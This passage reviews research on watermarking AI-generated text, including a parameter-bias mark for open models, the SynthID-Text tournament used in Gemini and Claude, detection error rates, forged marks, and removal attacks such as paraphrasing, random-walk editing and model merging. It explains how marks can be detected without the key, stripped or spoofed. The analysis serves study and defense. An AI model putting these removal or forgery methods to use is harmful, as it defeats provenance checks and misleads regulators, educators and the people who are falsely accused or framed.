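None of this contradicts the asymptotic proofs. Wang and colleagues broke the parameter sizes that fit into real text, and they say large enough parameters would restore security. All three attacks also start from the public encoding key, which an operator can keep secret, though secrecy wouldn't protect very small checks. Christ and Gunn do not appear to have published a reply, but the permuted-codes paper, from the same month, says motivated attackers can often learn the detection key at practical settings. Its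 example is an image watermark with three-bit checks, where an attacker can try every possible check against a collection of marked images. The new code has no sparse checks to find, but nobody seems to have worked out what sizes it would need in practice.

For text, the more immediate problem may be that the legitimate detector fails to find the watermark. Wang and colleagues tested the scheme on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with 1,024-token responses. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the detector found no watermarks. At 1.4 it recognised 60 percent of the responses, but the model was mixing languages, and at higher temperatures the text was nearly unreadable.

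### When users have the model

All the schemes so far work by controlling how the next token is sampled. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls the sampling and can delete the watermarking code. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), Christ, Gunn, Tal Malkin and Mariana Raykova therefore put the watermark in the model's parameters.

The last layer of a language model computes a score for each token, and one term of that score, the bias, does not depend on the preceding text. The developer adds to each token's bias a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε. The list of these numbers is the key. Raising a bias by 0.5 multiplies the token's weight by about 1.65, and lowering it by 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.61.

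The detector adds up the secret numbers for the distinct tokens in a text. These numbers average zero in unrelated text. If the model always chooses among many equally likely tokens, they average about ε², so a text with T distinct tokens scores about ε√T standard deviations above chance. For ε = 0.5 and 60 distinct tokens, the score is about 3.9 standard deviations. Counting each token only once helps prevent false alarms from repeated words.

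This makes the same words more likely every time, as a single red-green list would, so the watermark is no longer undetectable. Anyone who knows the original word frequencies fairly well can look for the difference.

The proof that the mark is unremovable assumes that an attacker who has seen the marked biases considers the original ones equally likely to lie in any direction from them, at distances that follow the same normal distribution. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives her 50,000 directions to choose from, so any change she makes is almost certain to point mostly the wrong way. To remove the mark, she has to move the biases roughly 60 times as far as the developer did, ignoring constant factors, and the proof uses that distance as its measure of lost quality.

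An attacker who knows the original biases can restore them, for instance if the developer has already released the unmarked model or if its design normally sets the biases to zero. For detection from text, the proof covers only attackers who change nothing but the last-layer biases. Christ and colleagues argue that an attacker who could remove the watermark by changing other parts of the model could use that change to learn how to alter the biases, but they leave the formal proof to future work.

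Their experiments used two of Meta's OPT models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, writing stories, essays and code of around 300 tokens. On the smaller model, the detector caught at least 80 percent of responses when ε was 0.5 or more. This leaves out responses with fewer than 20 distinct tokens. To simulate removal, they added further random noise to the biases of the larger model:

- With noise as large as the watermark, detection stayed above 80 percent for ε of at least 0.6.
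- With noise twice as large, at ε = 1, the detector still caught at least half of the responses, but the quality score had fallen to zero. Another language model gave the scores, and unmarked text averaged about 60 out of 100.
- With noise five times as large, quality was close to zero from ε = 0.6 upwards and detection mostly failed, partly because the output had become too repetitive to contain 20 distinct tokens.

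These results show that the trade-off exists, but they are little guide to what a capable attacker could do, because blind noise is about the least informed attack possible. The theoretical guarantee is also weak at this scale. At ε = 0.3, the bound on missed detections is uninformative below about 125 distinct tokens, and most of the responses had fewer than 100.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, tested the scheme on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B alongside their own competing scheme. With the threshold set for 1 percent false alarms, the detector caught more than 99 percent of 200-token passages, and about 72 percent after another language model had paraphrased them. No theorem guarantees this robustness, but a preference for certain words doesn't depend on their order, so it can survive rearrangement that would scramble a codeword. Bakshi and colleagues identify a weakness,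 which is that an attacker can reverse-engineer these fixed preferences. Their own scheme varies the favoured words with the context and caught more of the paraphrased passages, 91 percent on Llama and 79 percent on Mistral.

Users also alter open models for ordinary reasons. Compressing the parameters to 4 or 8 bits made almost no difference to the Christ scheme. Fine-tuning the watermarked Llama model to follow instructions left detection at 97 percent on news-style text and 71 percent on answers to instructions. The 71 percent was still the highest of the four schemes in that test. Further training on web text weakened all four watermarks.

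Merging, in which users average the parameters of two models, directly dilutes a mark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that marks made by editing the parameters survive merging better than marks trained into the model, but that current schemes generally don't survive common modifications. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), an equal merge with the unmarked model cut detection to 28 percent for the paper's own scheme and 14 percent or less for the schemes it was compared with, at a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

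## What a watermark can and cannot prove about where text came from

Google watermarks the text of its Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic has watermarked the text of its Claude models since August 2026. People who check a text for a watermark usually want to know whether the model wrote it, whether a missing watermark means that a person did, and who is responsible for the text. The answers depend partly on the watermarking scheme, and neither company uses the one that Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved undetectable.

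### The watermark in Gemini and Claude

Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with the EU AI Act. Article 50, as quoted by the copyright research centre CREATe, requires providers to ensure that AI output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". In July 2026, Anthropic signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to do this. The article itself is binding, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. Anthropic explains in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the marking by region.

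Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed for Gemini. Dathathri, See and colleagues describe it as a tournament in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). For each new token, the program draws candidates from the model in the normal way and pairs them off. A keyed function gives every token a score of 0 or 1. The higher-scoring token in each pair wins, and a random choice settles ties. The winners meet in a second round with fresh scores, and so on until one token is left. The detector recomputes the scores for a finished text. These scores average ½ in unrelated text and more in marked text.

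If a token has probability p and score g, and G is the total probability of all tokens that score 1, then the token wins a one-round tournament with probability

$$p\,(1+g-G).$$

Suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely, and "big" scores 1 while "large" scores 0. The average score, G, is then ½, and "big" wins 75 percent of the time. Under another key, "large" might have the advantage. Over all keys, a token's score g and the average G both average ½, so the token's average probability is still its original probability, p. The experiments mostly use 30 rounds. Running a tournament of that size would require 2^30 candidates, more than a billion, but the program can calculate the resulting probabilities without drawing the candidates.

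The scores depend on the key and the four preceding tokens. If the same four tokens recur within a response, the program leaves the next token unmarked. With this rule, a single whole response provably follows the original distribution, averaged over keys. Google put this version into Gemini. But the program doesn't keep its record of used contexts after the response ends, so the repeated-prompt test that exposes Aaronson's scheme works here too. Over 200 conversations, the one-round example would give "big" about 150 times instead of 100.

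SynthID-Text in this configuration therefore does not meet the 2023 definition of undetectability, which requires the watermark to stay undetectable over many prompts. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) confirmed this in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*. On their own copy of a marked model, they consistently found the watermark without the key, using a test designed for red-green schemes. They didn't run the test on the Gemini app, which is unsuited to thousands of similar prompts.

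The program can also store the contexts of the last K responses, so that K responses together follow the original distribution. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates this theorem but uses K = 1 in its own scheme. No fixed K is enough for undetectability, because a user can send more than K prompts. A larger K also weakens detection and takes more computation. If the program stored every context forever, common phrases would soon stop carrying a mark.

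Anthropic has not published how Claude's watermark handles contexts that recur across conversations. The company says readers cannot notice the pattern, which is a much weaker claim than cryptographic undetectability.

### Whether marking makes the prose worse

The announcement annoyed people who care about prose. John Gruber made the most detailed complaint in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Daring Fireball, 2026). He argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a program that picks words for the sake of a mark must sometimes pass over the best one. He also objected that Anthropic would do this even in private conversations. Anthropic had written that the choice between "overcast" and "grey" usually matters little to the reader, and Gruber took this as contempt for writing. 404 Media quotes the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis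 making a similar complaint.

Aaronson replied, in the comments on his blog, that Gruber was an ignoramus on this topic. The unmarked text was already one random sample from a huge number of possible texts, and replacing random choices with pseudorandom ones makes no difference that the user could detect.

For a single response, Aaronson is right. Gruber's argument works against a red-green list, and one commenter pointed out that the explanation Gruber had relied on demonstrates such a scheme. In a two-candidate tournament, the key is as likely to raise the best word's chance of being chosen as to lower it. A user who wants the most probable word every time would have to set the temperature to zero, which leaves no random choice for the watermark to influence.

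Gruber has a better point about the evidence. Google compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses and found no significant difference, but few people would click thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" was slightly better. In a smaller but more convincing test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference. Dathathri and colleagues do acknowledge that marked responses vary less from one to the next. An undetectable watermark would not reduce this variation.

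### When the detector finds a mark

Anthropic says a watermark shows only that Claude was likely involved at some point, not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

The chance that a flagged text is really watermarked depends on the false alarm rate and on how common watermarked text is. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 500 of them written by Claude and watermarked, with a detector that catches 95 percent of watermarked essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It flags 475 essays correctly and 95 wrongly, so one accusation in six is false. A keyed detector can use a much stricter threshold if the texts are long enough. Detectors that judge by style can't tighten their thresholds as much. *SoK*, a 2024 survey by Zhao, Gunn, Christ and 11 others, notes that the reported error rates of style-based detectors typically stay above one in 1,000 and come from limited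 test data.

A detector can correctly identify text that a model generated and still mislead readers about whose argument it is. Suppose a student writes a 1,000-token essay and asks Claude to fix the grammar. Claude generates the whole essay again but mostly copies it, and copied tokens can't carry the watermark because the model has no choice to make. If 30 tokens are choices between two equally likely options, they raise the total score under Aaronson's scoring rule by about 15, which the detector would miss because the standard deviation is about 32. If she asks for a more formal version instead, and 500 tokens become such choices, the total rises by about 250, or nearly eight standard deviations, and the detector would flag the essay even though the argument is entirely hers.

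In their slides, Christ and colleagues use two requests to ChatGPT, one to make an email more formal and one to correct grammar, to ask where to draw the line between AI-generated and natural text. They leave the question open. Soundness doesn't resolve it, because it covers only text written independently of the key, and an essay the model has edited is no longer independent of the key.

According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), Anthropic warned from the start that proofreading, formatting or translation could leave a watermark. Gruber concluded that nobody could safely use Claude to proofread. That seems about right for rewriting but too strong for light corrections. A translation carries the full watermark, even if the author wrote the original without help, because Claude chooses every word.

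Whether any of this is misconduct depends on what the teacher or publisher allowed. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* makes the same point about the opposite case, where a student has Claude write everything and then swaps enough synonyms to pass.

### When the detector finds nothing

A short factual answer is the simplest case of AI text without a detectable mark, because it leaves the model few choices of word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right continuation is "Mathematica". If a 40-token answer contains five free choices between two equally likely words, watermarking those choices raises Aaronson's score by 2.5, which is too little to detect when the standard deviation is 6.3. The EU code covers only text longer than 200 tokens, according to a summary that Gruber quotes.

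A bigger limitation is that Anthropic's detector looks only for Anthropic's key, so it cannot distinguish human writing from the text of another company's model or an open-weight one. Checking with every company's detector would help only with watermarked models, and it would raise the chance of a false alarm. With 50 independent detectors, each with a 1 percent false alarm rate, a human-written text would have about a 40 percent chance of setting off at least one.

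Even Claude's output may lack a usable mark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, this can happen if the text was generated before the model supported marking, or if someone has since paraphrased it, translated it or mixed it with other writing. Some older models may not mark reliably if a developer changes the temperature or similar settings.

### Forged marks and public detectors

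Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, so it cannot identify who asked for the text. It could at most show that the text came from Anthropic's model, and even that is uncertain if someone can forge the watermark.

In Zero Knowledge's *How ZK inspired AI Watermarking with Miranda Christ* (2025), Christ discussed how the properties of watermarks parallel those of zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The parallel does not extend to forgery. Soundness in a proof system holds even against someone trying to prove a false statement, but in a watermark it only protects against text being flagged by chance, because a forger can ask the model for marked text and work from that.

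The easiest forgery exploits a watermark's robustness to edits. A user asks a model for advice about a medicine, then changes only the dose in the answer, from 5 to 50 milligrams. A robust detector still flags the text, as it should, so the company behind the model appears to have given dangerous advice.

A more ambitious forger collects many marked responses and learns which words the key makes more likely in which contexts. Jovanović and colleagues tried this with 30,000 responses. On leading red-green schemes, more than 80 percent of their forgeries were well written and passed a detector with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. On SynthID-Text, only 4 percent succeeded, though this rose to 15 percent with 90,000 responses. The forgeries contained statistical traces that a separate test could detect. SynthID-Text has so far been difficult to forge, but the researchers didn't tailor their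 attack to it, and they expect that a larger budget might make forgery practical.

Some proposed watermarks include a user's identity, so a forger could frame a particular person, as *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) points out. Because watermarks can be forged, a guilty user can also claim that someone else put the mark there.

Letting everyone run the detector makes these problems worse. SynthID-Text, like the 2023 scheme, uses the same key to mark text and to detect the mark. If Anthropic published its key, anyone could write marked text by choosing high-scoring words, or edit marked text until the score fell below the threshold. If Anthropic keeps the key secret, everyone else has to rely on its answers. An online detector is a compromise, but attackers can submit drafts to it too. In early December 2026, Anthropic's detector was still in private preview.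 Regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations could apply for access, as could some companies that have to check their own output.

Digital signatures can separate the ability to add a watermark from the ability to detect it. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The publicly detectable scheme from 2023 hides a signature of one stretch of text in the words that follow it. But an ordinary signature becomes invalid if a single bit of the signed text changes, so correcting a typo can destroy the watermark.

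Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, give a construction that tolerates small changes. Their definition of unforgeability requires that any text an attacker gets past the detector be close to a response that the model actually gave her. The scheme divides the text into blocks and works as follows:

1. It computes a digest of each block, using a special hash that can show whether another block differs from this one in more than a set fraction of its bits.
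2. It signs the digest and hides both the digest and the signature in the next block, using an undetectable method that survives some errors, such as a pseudorandom code.
3. The detector extracts them from each block, checks the signature, and compares the digest with the preceding block.

A forger would have to fake a signature on a new digest or find a very different block that matches an old one, and the proof assumes both are infeasible. The detector can also use the digest to work out which bits have changed and recover the original wording. In the medicine example, the detector would still accept the altered text, but anyone checking could see that the model had written 5 milligrams.

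This answers a question that Christ's slides had listed as open, whether provably unforgeable watermarks are possible, while keeping undetectability and some robustness. The guarantee covers only substitutions; an inserted word can push the later blocks out of alignment. It doesn't cover the last block, because no later block contains its signature. The text also needs enough entropy to hold the digests, whose length is a constant fraction of the block's length. The secret-key version tolerates a constant fraction of changed bits, but in the version that anyone can check, the tolerable fraction shrinks as the blocks grow. Even a perfect signature identifies only the holder of the signing key, which for a chatbot is normally the company, not the person who typed the prompt.

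### How much misuse a watermark prevents

Someone with a reason to hide their use of AI will try to remove the watermark. Christ notes in her slides that no scheme can stop an adversary who "just knows how to speak coherently", such as a high school student, from writing unmarked text. It is harder to say whether a scheme can stop someone who needs the model's help.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that in general a watermark can't survive an attacker who tries to remove it. Their attacker has less computing power than the model, doesn't know the key, and doesn't need to know which scheme is in use. She has to preserve the quality of the marked text but not its meaning, because a cheating student, for example, can use any essay that would get the same grade.

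The first of the argument's two premises is that the attacker can tell whether a candidate answers the prompt as well as the original did. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that checking an answer is easier than writing one, and that the attacker can use the watermarked model itself to grade candidates.

The second is that she can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes will take her across the range of good answers. In the experiments, a small open model makes the changes by filling in a few blanked-out tokens at a time.

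The attacker changes the text, keeps the change if the quality has not dropped, and repeats. Eventually the text no longer depends on the original. A detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of all good answers, so the attacker almost certainly ends up with one it does not flag. On text from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack reduced the signals of three watermarks from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations to between 0.7 and 1.6. GPT-4's comparisons slightly favored the original texts, by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

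They expect stronger models to make this easier, and illustrate why with a thought experiment. If a prompt has N good answers, the attacker can add a numerical condition that only about one in N would meet. A model that could follow this instruction would have no choice of answers left in which to hide a watermark. But a model that could meet the condition only by trial and error would need about N attempts, which is far too many for an essay.

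The second premise is more doubtful. Commenters on Aaronson's blog objected that some good answers may be reachable only by a complete rewrite, and that the number of steps could be astronomically large. The theorem shows that the attack is efficient relative to this number, but not that the number is small.

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both premises. They altered texts for up to 1,000 steps and then asked language models which of two starting texts each had come from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the altered texts still contained traces of the originals. The best automatic judge of quality matched human judgements only 77 percent of the time. Attacks removed the watermark 26 percent of the time on average, and about 10 percent of the time once human reviewers had excluded texts whose quality had dropped.

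This is good evidence that the random walk falls short of the theory at practical lengths, but weaker evidence that watermarks are hard to remove, because an attacker only has to bring the score below the threshold, and the result can still resemble the original. Jovanović and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf paraphrasing program removed SynthID-Text's mark from more than 90 percent of texts of about 1,000 tokens, counting only good paraphrases. They attribute most of this weakness to seeding the scores with the four preceding tokens. A longer context makes the mark harder to forge, but it also means that each changed word spoils more scores, up to five with a context of four tokens.

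Removing a watermark still takes some effort. Jonas Geiping, one of the inventors of the red-green scheme, said in Search Engine Journal that clearing a long document takes more than a light paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept that a mark that resists only certain changes can be useful, because it makes cheating and misinformation more expensive or less convenient. But the extra effort may be small. By August 2026 Gruber was already recommending a web tool that rewrites Claude's prose and would remove the mark with one more copy and paste. He argued that most of the suspicion would fall on honest users.

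A watermark's value depends on whether the person holding the text wants to remove it. Zhao and colleagues list detecting misinformation, personalised scams and academic cheating among the uses, and in each case the culprit has a motive to remove the mark or to use an unmarked model. Keeping AI text out of training data is a more promising use. Most people who post a chatbot's answer online have no reason to paraphrase it first, and a developer loses little by discarding a few human texts by mistake. The survey concludes that watermarking can play a crucial role in AI safety but is "not a silver bullet", and Google DeepMind (2024) uses almost the same words about SynthID.

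The survey found the laws vague and urged legislators to consider what current watermarks can do. The EU code shows why this is needed, since the summary Gruber quotes says marks should survive ordinary processing such as copying, scanning and translation. A mark in the choice of words survives copying and accurate scanning, but not translation by another company's program, which replaces every word that carried the mark.
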